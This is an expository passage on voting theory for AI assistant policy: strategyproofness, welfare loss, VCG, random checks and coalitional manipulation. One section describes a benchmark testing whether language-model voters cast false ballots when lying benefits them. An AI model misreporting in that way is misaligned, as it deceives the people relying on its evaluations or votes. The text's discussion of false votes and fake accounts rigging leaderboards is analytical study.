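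Public leaderboards for AI models create a more obvious motive, because a high rank is good publicity for a model's developer. A small number of false votes can change a rank. Suppose two models have each taken part in 10,000 comparisons with evenly matched opponents, and their win rates are 50 and 50.7 per cent. About 140 extra wins would bring the lower model level with the higher one, whereas closing a gap of 5 percentage points would take about 1,100. False votes are therefore most effective between close rivals, whose order is already uncertain because each win rate has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points.

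### Do AI models misreport?

Developers increasingly use language models as evaluators, and AI agents may vote on behalf of people or take part in group decisions. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether such models cast false ballots when it would benefit them. The benchmark has 600 elections with five voters and three to five options, under five voting rules. The model being tested sees its assigned preferences and everyone else's ballots. In exactly half of the elections, it could get a better result by misreporting. Different prompts ask it to vote sincerely, remind it that honesty matters, or encourage it to seek the best outcome for itself.

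The paper gives results only for simple comparison strategies, so it doesn't show how often language models misreport. In elections where a profitable misreport exists, voting at random produces one 22 per cent of the time, with rates ranging from 13 per cent under Borda to 30 per cent under instant runoff. A model would have to beat these rates to show any skill at manipulation.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also describe a study of ability in smaller neural networks, in which Wesley Holliday and colleagues trained more than 100,000 networks to manipulate elections with limited information. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to exploit, and instant runoff was comparatively hard. In the new benchmark, a model that can run code could find the best ballot by trying every possible one, since there are at most 120. How often models misreport in the benchmark may therefore depend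 more on their willingness than on their skill, so the comparison between prompts will be informative.

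## How much welfare must be given up to make honesty the best policy?

A developer who expects people to misreport could switch to a strategyproof rule, under which nobody can gain by lying. Such a rule has to ignore much of what people report, so it may choose worse options than averaging would if everyone were honest.

With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because a person who votes against the option she prefers can only hurt its chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority rule is the only rule for two options that treats voters alike, treats the options alike and always responds to added support. But majority rule ignores how much people care, which is why referral beats direct answers among Ruth, Tom and Ines.

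### Why three options are harder

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that no voting rule has all of these properties:

- it picks a single winner without using chance;
- at least three options can win;
- people may rank the options in any order;
- nobody is a dictator, whose favourite always wins;
- nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

The theorem also covers rules that ask for scores instead of rankings, as Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018) note in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*.

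Every rule that elects any option a majority ranks first can be manipulated. Suppose three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. No option has a majority of first places, so the rule has to pick a winner some other way. If it picks A, the second voter can report CBA instead of BCA. C is then first on two of the three ballots, so it wins, and she prefers it to A. If the rule picks B or C, one of the other voters can do the same.

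The full theorem doesn't assume majority rule. Its proof can start from the fact that everyone together can elect a shared first choice. A similar cycle shows that if a group has this power under a strategyproof rule, some smaller part of the group must too. Repeating the argument shrinks the group to one person, the dictator.

### What chance allows

In 1977, Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that use people's rankings to set each option's chance of winning. Such a rule is strategyproof if nobody can raise her expected utility by misreporting, whatever her utilities are. He proved that every strategyproof rule chooses at random, with fixed probabilities, among rules that each either depend on one person's ballot or can elect only two of the options.

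Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use results by Salvador Barberà to explain that if the rule must also treat all people and all options alike, it can combine only two procedures. One draws a ballot at random and elects one of its options, where each position on the ballot has a fixed chance of being chosen and lower positions never have a higher chance than those above them. The other draws two options at random and holds a vote between them.

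The table applies some of these rules to the earlier example, in which 45 people value A, B and C at 1, 0.8 and 0, and 55 value them at 0, 0.6 and 1.

| Strategyproof rule | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 45% | 0% | 55% | 50.5 |
| Any option at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 56.3 |
| Majority vote between two random options | 0% | 33% | 67% | 59.7 |
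| Either of a random person's top two | 22.5% | 50% | 27.5% | 59.8 |

No strategyproof rule that uses only rankings and treats all people alike and all options alike can achieve welfare above 59.8 here. The best option, B, provides 69, so making honesty the best policy means giving up at least 13 per cent of the available welfare. When C's supporters lied under score averaging, welfare was 55, a loss of 20 per cent.

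However, the developer can't be sure which of these lotteries is best. If everyone valued B at 0.1, the rankings would be the same, but drawing from people's top two would yield only 30 points, compared with 50.5 under random dictatorship.

These lotteries also lose the main benefit of a large population. Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, points out that if a rule draws a random ballot and picks an option from it with probability proportional to the points a scoring rule assigns, each option's chance of winning is proportional to its total score. Suppose seven options compete under Borda, and the best averages 3.6 points per person while the others average 2.9 each. In a large population, ordinary Borda picks the best option almost every time, even if only a random sample votes. The strategyproof version picks it 17 per cent of the time, however many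 people vote. A vote between two random options can't elect it more than 29 per cent of the time, because the draw usually leaves it out. Random dictatorship does well only if most people share the same favourite.

Procaccia measures this loss by comparing the expected score of the lottery's winner with the highest score. For any scoring rule, the proportional lottery guarantees at least about 1/√m of the highest score, where m is the number of options. For plurality, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a fraction that shrinks more slowly than 1/√m as m grows. For example, if one of 100 options gets 10 per cent of first choices and the other 99 split the rest evenly, the lottery's expected score is 18 per cent of the highest score.

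The guarantee for Borda is slightly over one half. Picking an option at random already guarantees one half, because the average Borda score is half the maximum. Procaccia proves that no strategyproof rule can do much better than one half.

### The price in total welfare

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen measure total welfare directly. They scale each person's utilities so that her worst option is worth 0 and her best is worth 1, and ask what share of the best possible welfare a rule guarantees on average. This share is 1 divided by the distortion. Random dictatorship and picking one of the m options at random both guarantee only about 1/m.

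Their own rule picks any option at random three quarters of the time. Otherwise it draws a random person and picks at random from her √m favourite options, rounded down. It guarantees a share of at least

0.37 × m^(−3/4)

The proof needs to consider only populations in which each person either likes an option, with a utility close to 1, or doesn't, with a utility close to 0. They show that the worst case always has this form. With 10,000 options, there are three possibilities:

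- At most 20 per cent of people like the best option. Everyone likes at least one option, so a random option is worth at least 1/10,000 per person. Using one three quarters of the time yields at least 0.0375 per cent of the best option's welfare.
- People like five or more options each on average. A random option is then worth at least 5/10,000 per person, which again yields at least 0.0375 per cent.
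- More than 20 per cent of people like the best option, and people like fewer than five options on average. At most 5 per cent of people can then like more than 100 options, so at least 15 per cent have the best option among their top 100. The rule draws it from one of their ballots with a probability of at least ¼ × 0.15/100, or 0.0375 per cent.

That is almost four times the guarantee from choosing at random, but still tiny. With fewer than 54 options, the formula gives less than 1/m, so it isn't useful for a short list of policies.

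Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also prove that, with many people and m ≥ 20 options, no strategyproof rule that uses only rankings can guarantee more than about 5 × m^(−2/3) of the maximum possible welfare. The same limit applies to rules that pick one person at random and use only that person's utilities.

Their construction makes the best option hard to recognise from any one ballot. Suppose there are 1,000 options, including Z. Each of the other 999 has one supporter who loves it and cares about no other option. Another 100 people value Z at almost 1, but each ranks nine other options just above it, and no two of them share any of those nine. Z's total value is almost 100, while no other option's is more than about 2.

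A strategyproof rule that draws one ballot can't give the tenth option on it more than a 10 per cent chance. If it did, some option ranked above it would have a smaller chance, and the voter could gain by swapping the two on the ballot. Such a rule elects Z at most about 1 per cent of the time and delivers about 3 per cent of the possible welfare. A vote between two random options includes Z 0.2 per cent of the time.

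Lee (2019), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, gives a truthful rule whose welfare guarantee matches the ceiling. The rule draws a person at random and, with equal probability, picks either her favourite option or one of her top m^(1/3), where m is the number of options. It guarantees a share of the maximum welfare proportional to m^(−2/3). Lee says that no truthful scheme can do better, but the ceiling doesn't cover rules that combine several people's utilities.

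### How much of the loss is due to honesty

Rankings leave out a lot of information, so some of this loss would remain even if nobody lied. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) separates the loss caused by missing information from the loss caused by lying. The table shows how the best possible distortion grows with the number of options, ignoring constant factors.

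| Rule | Each person's utilities add up to 1 | Each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging utilities, if everyone is honest | 1 | 1 |
| Best lottery using rankings, if everyone is honest | √m | √m |
| Best strategyproof lottery using rankings | √(m ln m) | m^(2/3) |

In the first column of results, making the rule strategyproof weakens the welfare guarantee by a factor of only about √(ln m), or 2.6 with 1,000 options. The lottery described earlier, which gives 1/k points to a person's kth choice, achieves this. Ebadian and colleagues credit Umang Bhaskar, Varsha Dani and Abheek Ghosh with noticing in 2018 that this lottery is strategyproof and proving that no strategyproof rule does better by more than a constant factor. In the other column, strategyproofness weakens the guarantee by a factor of m^(1/6), or about 3.2 with 1,000 options.

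In the worst case, a developer who already collects only rankings therefore gives up fairly little welfare by using a strategyproof rule, while one who collects honest utilities gives up much more because she starts from a distortion of 1.

These guarantees depend on scaling everyone's utilities to the same total or range, which hides larger stakes like Ruth's. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) proves that without this scaling, no truthful lottery can guarantee more than 1/m of the best welfare in a large enough population, unless it uses payments or can verify reports. A developer could guarantee as much by ignoring the reports and choosing one of the m options at random.

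### Do reported utilities help?

Strategyproof rules can make some use of utilities. Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz devised one for three options, the quadratic lottery, which draws a random person and looks at the value α that she gives her middle option on a scale from 0 to 1. It then chooses

- her favourite with probability (4 − α²)/6;
- her middle option with probability (1 + 2α)/6;
- her last choice with probability (1 − α)²/6.

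Overstating α makes the middle option more likely to win and her favourite less likely. If the middle option's true value to her is u, her expected utility is (4 − α² + u + 2uα)/6, which is highest when α = u.

With three options, combining this lottery with random dictatorship guarantees at least 66 per cent of the best welfare. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that the best strategyproof rule using only rankings guarantees between 61.6 and 64.1 per cent, so the utilities help a little, though not in every population. In the 45/55 example, the quadratic lottery yields 57.9 points, less than the 59.8 available from rankings.

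No strategyproof rule can guarantee 94 per cent of the maximum total utility, even if it uses everyone's utilities. Suppose two people value B at 1 and C at 0, while a third values C at 1 and B at 0. They value A at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 respectively, so A has the highest total utility, 2.3, and B is next with 2. To achieve 94 per cent of 2.3, a rule must choose A at least 54 per cent of the time. The person who values A at 0.7 then has an expected utility of at most 0.838.

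If she instead reports that A is worth almost nothing to her, B appears to be the best option, and the rule has to deliver 94 per cent of 2, or 1.88. But to keep her from gaining by this lie, it can give her a true expected utility of at most 0.838. Under that limit, it can deliver at most 1.84, so no rule can meet both requirements.

Rules that use utilities face much tighter limits when there are many options. Bhaskar and Ghosh (2018), in *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, prove that if each person's utilities add up to 1, the distortion of any truthful lottery still grows at least in proportion to √m, where m is the number of options. This is close to what strategyproof rules achieve with rankings alone. Bhaskar and Ghosh also show that the loss nearly disappears if the rule may leave people a small incentive to lie.

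### Choosing a point on a line

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order. It does not apply when the options lie on a line and everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has an ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction.

Suppose an assistant's caution about medicines can range from 0, where it always answers, to 10, where it always refers the user to a doctor. Ruth's ideal is 2, Tom's is 6 and Ines's is 7. The average is 5, but Ines could raise it to 6 by reporting 10. The median is 6, and nobody can move it closer to their own ideal by misreporting. If Ruth reports 0, for example, the median stays at 6.

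Electing the option with the highest median rating isn't strategyproof, but this rule is, because the median ideal point is itself the decision.

The median also maximises total welfare if everyone's utility falls by the same amount for each step away from her ideal. But if Ruth loses four times as much per step as Tom or Ines, the best setting is 2, with a total loss of 9, compared with 17 at the median of 6. The developer can correct this by adding fixed votes, an idea that Hervé Moulin developed in 1980, and still give no one a reason to lie. Two extra votes at 2 would move the median to 2. The fixed votes must not depend on anyone's report, so the developer needs some other evidence that people like Ruth have more at stake.

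Single-peaked preferences are plausible for a setting such as caution or length, but much less so for whole replies, which differ in many ways at once. Even on a single scale, someone might accept a full answer or a clear referral but dislike a vague compromise. Taking the median would then no longer guarantee that people do best by reporting honestly.

### Charging people for their influence

If people can pay money, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule can choose the best option and still make honesty the best policy. Each person reports what each option is worth to her in money. The rule picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each person the loss that her participation causes everyone else.

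Suppose one person values B $5 more than A, and two others each value A $2 more than B. B's total value is $1 higher, so the rule chooses B. Without the first person, the rule would have chosen A and the other two would have been $4 better off in total, so she pays $4 and still gains $1. The other two pay nothing because neither of them changed the result.

Reporting $100 wouldn't help the first person, since she would get the same option for the same price. If she reported less than $4, she would lose B and her $1 gain. If the second person reported −$3.50, A would win, but she would pay $3 for a change worth only $2 to her. The charge makes each person account for the losses she imposes on others, so she does best when the total is as high as possible.

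Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that adding up these reports makes sense because everyone's values are in dollars. Relying on dollars is a serious weakness for a developer who wants to maximise welfare. A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so differences in wealth reintroduce the problem of unknown scale factors. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 point of utility to Tom and to Ines but 2 points to Ruth. Her 6-point gain from direct answers is then worth only $3 to her, while the others would together pay $4 for referral. Referral wins, although direct answers provide more welfare.

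The money also has to go somewhere. In the $5 example, B is only $1 better than A in total, so if the $4 payment leaves the group, the three people end up $3 worse off than if they had chosen A. Sharing the payment equally among them would give the second person a reason to lie. By reporting −$2.90 instead of −$2, she would raise the first person's payment to $4.90 and her own share from $1.33 to $1.63. If the developer kept the payments, it would profit from disagreement among its users.

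VCG is also vulnerable to collusion. If the second and third people both report −$100, A wins and neither pays anything, because A would still win if just one of their reports were removed. On an online platform, one person with two accounts could do the same.

### Honesty that depends on beliefs

Strategyproofness requires honesty to be the best policy whatever other people report. A weaker condition, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires honesty to be best only on average, given what a person believes about the others and assuming the others are honest. A rule that satisfies the weaker condition may still reward lying in some situations, as long as people can't predict those situations well enough to benefit.

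Even this condition rules out fully efficient decisions without payments. In *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) study rules under which people report utilities between 0 and 1, without rescaling. They call a rule efficient if no other rule would raise one person's expected utility without lowering another's, with expectations calculated before people learn their own preferences. They prove that an efficient rule can make honesty best on average only if it is a dictatorship. The result applies to two or more options and allows correlated utilities, but it requires every combination of utilities to be possible.

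The proof first shows that every efficient rule maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Unless one person has all the weight, somebody has a positive weight of at most one half. She gains on average by reporting her best option as 1 and her worst as 0, even if her true utilities are 0.6 and 0.5. The theorem doesn't bound how much welfare a developer must give up to prevent this, so a rule that prevents it could still come close to efficiency.

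*The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2022) explains why such rules can't use the size of people's stakes. Suppose Ruth's utilities are exactly twice Tom's for every option. They then rank all lotteries over the options in the same order. If reporting Ruth's numbers led to a better lottery than reporting Tom's, Tom would report Ruth's numbers instead.

A rule can respond to relative strength of preference, as the quadratic lottery does, because someone whose middle option is worth 0.8 on her own scale ranks some lotteries differently from someone whose middle option is worth 0.6. Kikuchi and Koriyama report two results about such rules. Lars Ehlers and colleagues proved in 2020, under a continuity condition, that a Bayesian incentive compatible rule can respond on average to a change in someone's utilities only if the change alters how she ranks lotteries. Semin Kim showed in 2017 that rules using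 relative strength of preference can achieve more total welfare than any rule that uses only rankings of the options. A developer can therefore learn how much a person likes a compromise relative to her other options, but not how much the whole decision matters to her.

The developer can still take account of stakes if she has other evidence about them. Yaron Azrieli and Semin Kim showed in 2014 that, with two options and independent preferences, the best Bayesian incentive compatible rules are weighted majority votes. If the developer knows that rural users like Ruth gain 6 points on average from their preferred policy and others gain 2, she can give their votes weights of 6 and 2. Direct answers then beat referral by 6 to 4. Users have no reason to lie about their preferences, because their weights don't depend on how they vote, but they may have a reason to lie about where they live.

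Some developers may be unwilling to give people unequal votes. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025) studies choices between two options in which the rule must treat identical reports the same way, whoever makes them. Using reported intensities can't improve on majority rules with two people, but it sometimes can with three or more, because a rule that uses them can give more influence to people who have more at stake on average.

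A developer with many decisions to make can also link them. Kikuchi and Koriyama describe a 2007 result by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showing that linking many independent copies of a decision can come close to any efficient rule. For example, a developer might ask users about 100 separate policies and let each user mark only 20 as very important, if that is how many she would normally care strongly about. Exaggerating on one policy would leave her one fewer mark for the others. This reveals which policies matter most to each user, but a user with more at stake on all 100 still gets the same 20 marks.

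## Does a large population make lying pointless?

Strategyproof rules give up some welfare to remove every incentive to lie, including incentives too small to notice. In a population of a million, one report almost never changes the outcome, so a person can expect to gain almost nothing by misreporting. If people are honest whenever a lie would gain them so little, a developer could keep using score averaging or Borda and ignore strategic misreporting.

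### How much one lie can gain

Carroll (2013), in *A Quantitative Approach to Incentives*, judges a voting rule by the most a voter could expect to gain from misreporting, with the voter's utilities scaled from 0 to 1. This maximum covers all utilities and beliefs the voter could have, as long as the voter treats everyone else's votes as independent draws from the same distribution.

Plurality does well on this measure. Suppose a voter's favourite, A, has no chance of winning, she likes B almost as much, and she thinks each other voter is equally likely to choose B or C. Switching her vote to B helps only if B and C are otherwise tied. With n other voters, the probability of a tie is about √(2/(πn)), which is 8 per cent for 100 voters and 0.08 per cent for a million. Carroll proves that the maximum gain under plurality shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

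Under some other rules, one person can gain by lying however many people vote. One such rule strikes out every option that anybody ranks last, and uses plurality if none is left. In the earlier example, where 45 people rank the policies ABC and 55 rank them CBA, this rule strikes out A and C, so B wins. If one of C's supporters falsely ranks B last, no option survives, and C wins on first choices. She gains 0.4, and would gain as much in a population of a million with the same proportions.

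Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish proposed a different test in 2015, which they call strategy-proofness in the large. As Núñez and Pivato explain in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, the test is whether a person could still gain by lying when her beliefs stay fixed and the population grows without limit. Her beliefs must give every possible report some chance of occurring.

A large population makes lying pointless under score averaging, because one person's influence on the average shrinks toward zero as the population grows. People can still gain by lying under a rule that charges them whatever they say the chosen option is worth to them. In a huge population, a person's report has almost no effect on the choice but determines her whole bill, so she does best to report zero.

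The strike-out rule passes this test, although it fails Carroll's. If every report has some chance of occurring, somebody else in a large enough population will almost certainly rank B last anyway. But a person in a real population may not be sure of that, so Carroll's measure seems safer for collective decisions.

Adding randomness can further reduce the gain from lying. Suppose two policies compete under score averaging, and the developer adds a random number between −0.005n and 0.005n to one total. A self-interested liar can shift the gap between the totals by at most 1 point, so she changes the outcome with probability at most 100/n, whatever the others report. With a million people, that is 1 in 10,000, and the noise lowers welfare by at most 0.005 per person. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) reports that this general approach can hold the gain from lying to the order of 1/n, but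 that an impossibility result like Gibbard's holds if the gain has to shrink faster than 1/n².

Even a tiny gain can be a reason to lie, though, because lying often takes no extra effort. Typing 0 is as easy as typing 0.6. Someone who believes her report almost never matters also has almost nothing to lose by lying, so a large population alone gives her no reason to be honest.

### Random checks

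Núñez and Pivato supply such a reason by changing the rule slightly. With probability 1 − q, the developer applies an ordinary rule, such as Borda. With probability q, it draws one person and two options at random and adopts whichever option that person ranked higher. They compare this to a tax audit, which can discourage evasion even if it is rare.

If a person is checked, she does best if she ranked the options honestly. If the ordinary rule applies, lying can help her only when she is pivotal. Both events are unlikely, and her best report therefore depends on whether being checked or being pivotal matters more to her.

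Let τ be the highest probability that anyone gives to a near-tie, meaning a result that a single ballot could change. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, a lie gains at most 1 in a near-tie, so its expected gain is at most

(1 − q) × τ

Each person has a probability of q/n of being checked. A false ranking puts at least one pair of options in the wrong order, and the check picks that pair with probability 2/(m(m − 1)), where m is the number of options. If g is the smallest difference between her utilities for any two options, lying costs her at least

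(q/n) × 2g/(m(m − 1))

Honesty is her best policy if the cost is at least as large as the gain, which requires

q/(1 − q) ≥ nτ × m(m − 1)/(2g)

The last factor is the ratio of the largest possible gain to the smallest possible loss. With five options and a smallest gap of 0.1, it is 10/0.1, or 100. If n is 1,000,000 and τ is 10^−10, then nτ is 0.0001 and q has to be about 0.01. Even if every check produced a worthless outcome, a q of 0.01 would lose only 1 per cent of the available welfare, compared with the 20 per cent lost to dishonest scores in the 45/55 example.

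Checks become less burdensome as the population grows only if nτ tends to 0. Núñez and Pivato then set q to √(nτ), which also tends to 0 but more slowly, so the checks eventually outweigh the temptation to lie for almost everybody. The exceptions are people who are nearly indifferent between two options and lose very little by reversing them.

The method also works for other ballots. Under approval voting, the developer draws one voter and one option at random, adopts the option if that voter approved it, and otherwise picks any option at random. Each voter does best by approving exactly the options she values above her average for all the options.

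Checking scores is harder because the developer has to compare lotteries. Suppose a supporter of C values B at 0.6 but reports 0. A check might compare B with a lottery that gives a 20 per cent chance of C and an 80 per cent chance of A. Her report implies that she prefers the lottery, so she gets something worth 0.2 to her instead of 0.6. With three options and probabilities in steps of a tenth, there are 435 such comparisons instead of three, and only a few would penalise a small exaggeration. Like other rules based on how people rank lotteries, these checks can't reveal how much a person has at stake overall.

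### How unlikely a near-tie has to be

In Núñez and Pivato's main example, every voter is sure that each pair of options has a clear leader and treats other voters' scores as roughly independent. The chance of a near-tie then falls exponentially as the population grows. With a million voters and two options, an expected split of 50.3 to 49.7 is enough to reduce τ to about 10^−10.

This requires people to know the expected split almost exactly. Someone who is unsure of it should think a near-tie far more likely. Under score averaging, a near-tie requires the average lead per person to be within 1/n of zero. If someone gives a lead of zero a probability density of f, their probability of a near-tie, τ, is about 2f/n. So nτ is about 2f, which doesn't shrink as the population grows.

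The table shows how large q has to be for a million people when the ratio of gains to losses is 100. Leads are in points per 100 people.

| Belief about the lead | τ | nτ | Smallest q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote is a separate coin toss | 0.0008 | 800 | 99.999% |
| Anything from −10 to 10, equally likely | 0.00001 | 10 | 99.9% |
| About 4, with a standard deviation of 1 | 2.7 × 10^−8 | 0.03 | 73% |
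| About 5, with a standard deviation of 1 | 3 × 10^−10 | 0.0003 | 3% |
| About 6, with a standard deviation of 1 | 1.2 × 10^−12 | 0.000001 | 0.01% |

In the first row, τ falls only as 1/√n, so nτ grows and checks become less practical as more people vote. In the first two rows, the developer would almost always be following one random person's preference between two random options, which defeats the purpose of asking everybody. Checks are practical only in the last two rows, where people are already nearly certain which option will win.

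Núñez and Pivato suggest that their condition can also hold when a person thinks a race is perfectly even, if she expects voters to follow one another. Their proposition for this case requires the spread of possible leads to grow faster than n. But no voter can give an option more than 1 point, so the lead can never exceed n, and no belief can meet the requirement.

A different voting rule can't remove the difficulty in evenly divided populations. *A Quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem without Neutrality* (2014) shows that if every ranking is equally likely for every person, the chance that somebody could gain by lying falls no faster than an inverse power of n under any rule that isn't close to an unmanipulable one. Núñez and Pivato accept that their method fails under this assumption, but call the assumption implausible for a real society. They are right that real preferences are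 rarely so balanced, but uncertainty about who is ahead is common and causes nearly as much trouble.

The chance of a near-tie also depends on how many other people lie. In the 45/55 example, B's honest lead over C is 14 points per 100 people, which looks safe, but people should expect a tie if they expect about 42 per cent of C's supporters to report B as worthless. Eggers and Nowacki argue in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically* that measures of a rule's weakness to strategic voting should account for both uncertainty about the result and other people's strategic votes.

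### Incentives too small to notice

Even where the condition holds, the penalty for lying is tiny. In the example with a q of 0.01, a person who lies about one pair of options can lose as little as 10^−10 of the difference between her best and worst options. If that difference were worth $10,000 to her, she would lose a ten-thousandth of a cent.

Such an incentive works only on someone who calculates her influence correctly. If she thinks she has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result when it is really one in ten billion, she will overestimate the gain from lying by a factor of 10,000. The checks would then not deter her. She might also overestimate her chance of being checked, which would make her more honest. Habit, conscience or annoyance with the other side could easily outweigh both calculations.

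For some decisions, the developer of an AI assistant could use a stronger check that isn't possible in elections. The developer could occasionally give a user the behaviour she ranked higher herself, instead of imposing one person's preference on everybody. If each user has a probability c of being checked this way, lying lowers her expected payoff by c/100 in the example, instead of q/(100n). She then does best by being honest if c is at least about 100τ. If she thinks any lead from −10 to 10 is equally likely, a c of 0.1 per cent is enough, whereas q would have to be 99.9 per cent. This would work only for behaviour that can safely differ between users, and only if people care about their own assistant and not about everyone else's.

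### Is the problem "essentially solved"?

In his 2013 working paper, Pivato leaves out strategic voting because he considers the problem of implementing the utilitarian choice "essentially solved" for his purposes. His main reason is a body of theory called virtual implementation, which Hitoshi Matsushima, Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen introduced around 1990. A designer looks for a procedure whose equilibrium produces the desired option with probability close to 1, and accepts a small chance of something else. Accepting that chance lets the designer use rare random outcomes to reward honesty, as Núñez and Pivato do.

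The strongest results assume that people have complete information about one another. Abreu and Sen proved that a designer can then virtually implement any rule in Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only her own report. Abreu and Matsushima later replaced equilibrium with a process in which people repeatedly rule out bad strategies, each assuming that the others do the same. For a million users of an assistant, complete information would mean that each user knows everyone else's preferences, in which case the developer could learn them all by asking a few users.

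Other results do not assume complete information. Roberto Serrano and Rajiv Vohra showed in 2005 that virtual implementation remains possible for a very large class of rules in Bayesian Nash equilibrium. But this equilibrium still requires people to predict correctly how everyone with given preferences and beliefs will act. Núñez and Pivato consider this unrealistic for very large populations and describe most procedures in this literature as rather abstract. Their own main theorems allow mistaken beliefs, provided that nobody thinks a near-tie is at all likely.

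The random outcomes have to be acceptable too. A 1 per cent chance of an odd default tone does little harm, but a 1 per cent chance of adopting a dangerous policy on medicines could be much worse than the lying it prevents. The developer could restrict checks to safe options, but people could then lie freely about the others. The developer must also accept the result of a bad draw. If users expect it to rerun any lottery with an embarrassing result, the checks will no longer deter lying.

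Pivato gives a second reason, which applies when the Condorcet winner also maximizes total welfare. The developer can hold a series of majority votes between two options at a time. Suppose B is the Condorcet winner, people first choose between A and B, and the winner of that vote then faces C. Everyone can see that B would beat C in the last vote, so choosing B in the first vote makes B the final winner, while choosing A leads to whichever of A and C would win the last vote. A majority prefers B to either, so B wins even if everybody votes strategically.

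This procedure needs no lotteries, but people have to predict the later votes correctly. It also elects the Condorcet winner even when that is the wrong choice, as C is in the 45/55 example.

Pivato's claim is therefore reasonable about what is mathematically possible if a designer accepts a little randomness, but it doesn't give a developer a procedure that would keep a million partly informed people honest in a close contest.

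### People who lie together

Everything so far concerns one person acting alone. Overturning B's lead in the 45/55 example takes about 233,000 liars per million people, and that many succeed almost every time. With a q of 0.01, a check falls on one of them only 0.23 per cent of the time. If they could coordinate, each would almost certainly gain 0.4 and would risk very little.

Checks on reports can still weaken a loosely organized group. If 300,000 people plan to lie, the plan doesn't depend on any one of them, so each would do slightly better to report honestly and let the others lie. This reasoning won't sway members who follow instructions from an employer or a campaign, or who enjoy taking part.

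A person with many accounts is more dangerous, because she doesn't have to persuade anyone. In the example with 100 people, 15 fake accounts that score C at 1 and B at 0 are enough to elect C, whereas 24 of C's real supporters would have to lie. She could also elect C with 36 extra accounts that honestly score B at 0.6. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, since under random dictatorship each extra account increases her chance of being the voter who is picked. The developer has to verify that each account belongs to a different person.

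The number of people needed to change the result depends on how evenly the population is divided. If a million people vote as if by tossing coins, the typical lead is about 1,000 votes, so an organised group of 1,000, or 0.1 per cent of voters, can often decide the result. A group that small could not overturn a lead of 10 per cent.

Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, studied a model in which a share θ of people have the same ranking and everyone else's is random. A result is manipulable if the people who prefer some other option could elect it by changing their ballots together. As the population grows, the probability that the result is manipulable approaches 1 if θ is below a critical value and 0 if θ is above it, exponentially fast in both cases.

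For plurality with three options, the critical value of θ is 1/7. If the shared ranking puts A first, A is the first choice of a share θ + (1 − θ)/3 of people, while a share (1 − θ)/2 prefer B to A. If everyone who prefers B to A voted for B, they would outnumber A's first-choice supporters when θ is below 1/7.

Under instant runoff with three options, any positive θ is enough to make a large population safe. A then has more than a third of the first places, so its opponents can't eliminate it in the first round by pushing both B and C ahead of it. In the second round, a majority prefers A to whichever option remains. This is a strong argument for instant runoff when organised groups are the main threat, but the calculation includes only how many people prefer A, not how much they care.

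A result in Dasgupta and Maskin's *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (2020) poses a similar trade-off. They require a rule to resist lying by groups as well as individuals, to treat people alike and options alike, and to meet a few other standard conditions. On any set of possible preferences where some rule meets all these requirements, majority rule is the only one that does. In the usual example, single-peaked preferences, majority rule picks the median ideal point, which even a group can't move to its own advantage by lying. But majority rule still takes no account of stakes like Ruth's.

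### When people know different things

People may also misreport because of what they know, even if they all want the same outcome. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote on a question with two answers will almost certainly be right if there are many voters and each is independently more likely than not to be right. This assumes that everyone votes according to her own evidence, but David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that doing so may not be sensible.

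*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a vote on a restrictive pandemic policy that everyone wants only if the virus is dangerous. Each person receives a private signal that points to danger 90 per cent of the time if the virus is dangerous and 40 per cent of the time if it isn't.

Suppose ten other people vote according to their signals, and an eleventh receives a signal of danger. Her vote matters only if the others split five to five. Such a split is about 135 times as likely if the virus is not dangerous as if it is. If she thought both states equally likely beforehand, the split and her own signal together put the odds at 60 to 1 against danger, so she should vote against the policy. Núñez and Pivato describe a remedy by Jean-François Laslier and Jörgen Weibull, who give each voter a small chance of deciding the outcome alone.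 This gives her a reason to vote according to her own signal.

However, honest votes can mislead the developer. Suppose people see a signal of danger 80 per cent of the time if the virus is dangerous and 60 per cent of the time if it isn't. If everyone votes according to her signal, the policy always wins in a large population, even when nobody who knew the facts would want it. If people who see a signal of danger instead support the policy only 70 per cent of the time, and everyone else still opposes it, support is 56 per cent when the virus is dangerous and 42 per cent when it isn't, so the majority is right in both cases.

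Han and colleagues prove that strategic voters will make such corrections under certain conditions. They consider votes between two options in large populations, where some people have a fixed preference and others want whichever option suits the facts. In every equilibrium where no group could gain appreciably by changing its votes together, the result is almost certainly what a majority would choose if it knew the facts. The possibility of group action helps because if everybody always voted for one option, no individual could change the result, but a group that preferred to follow the evidence could.

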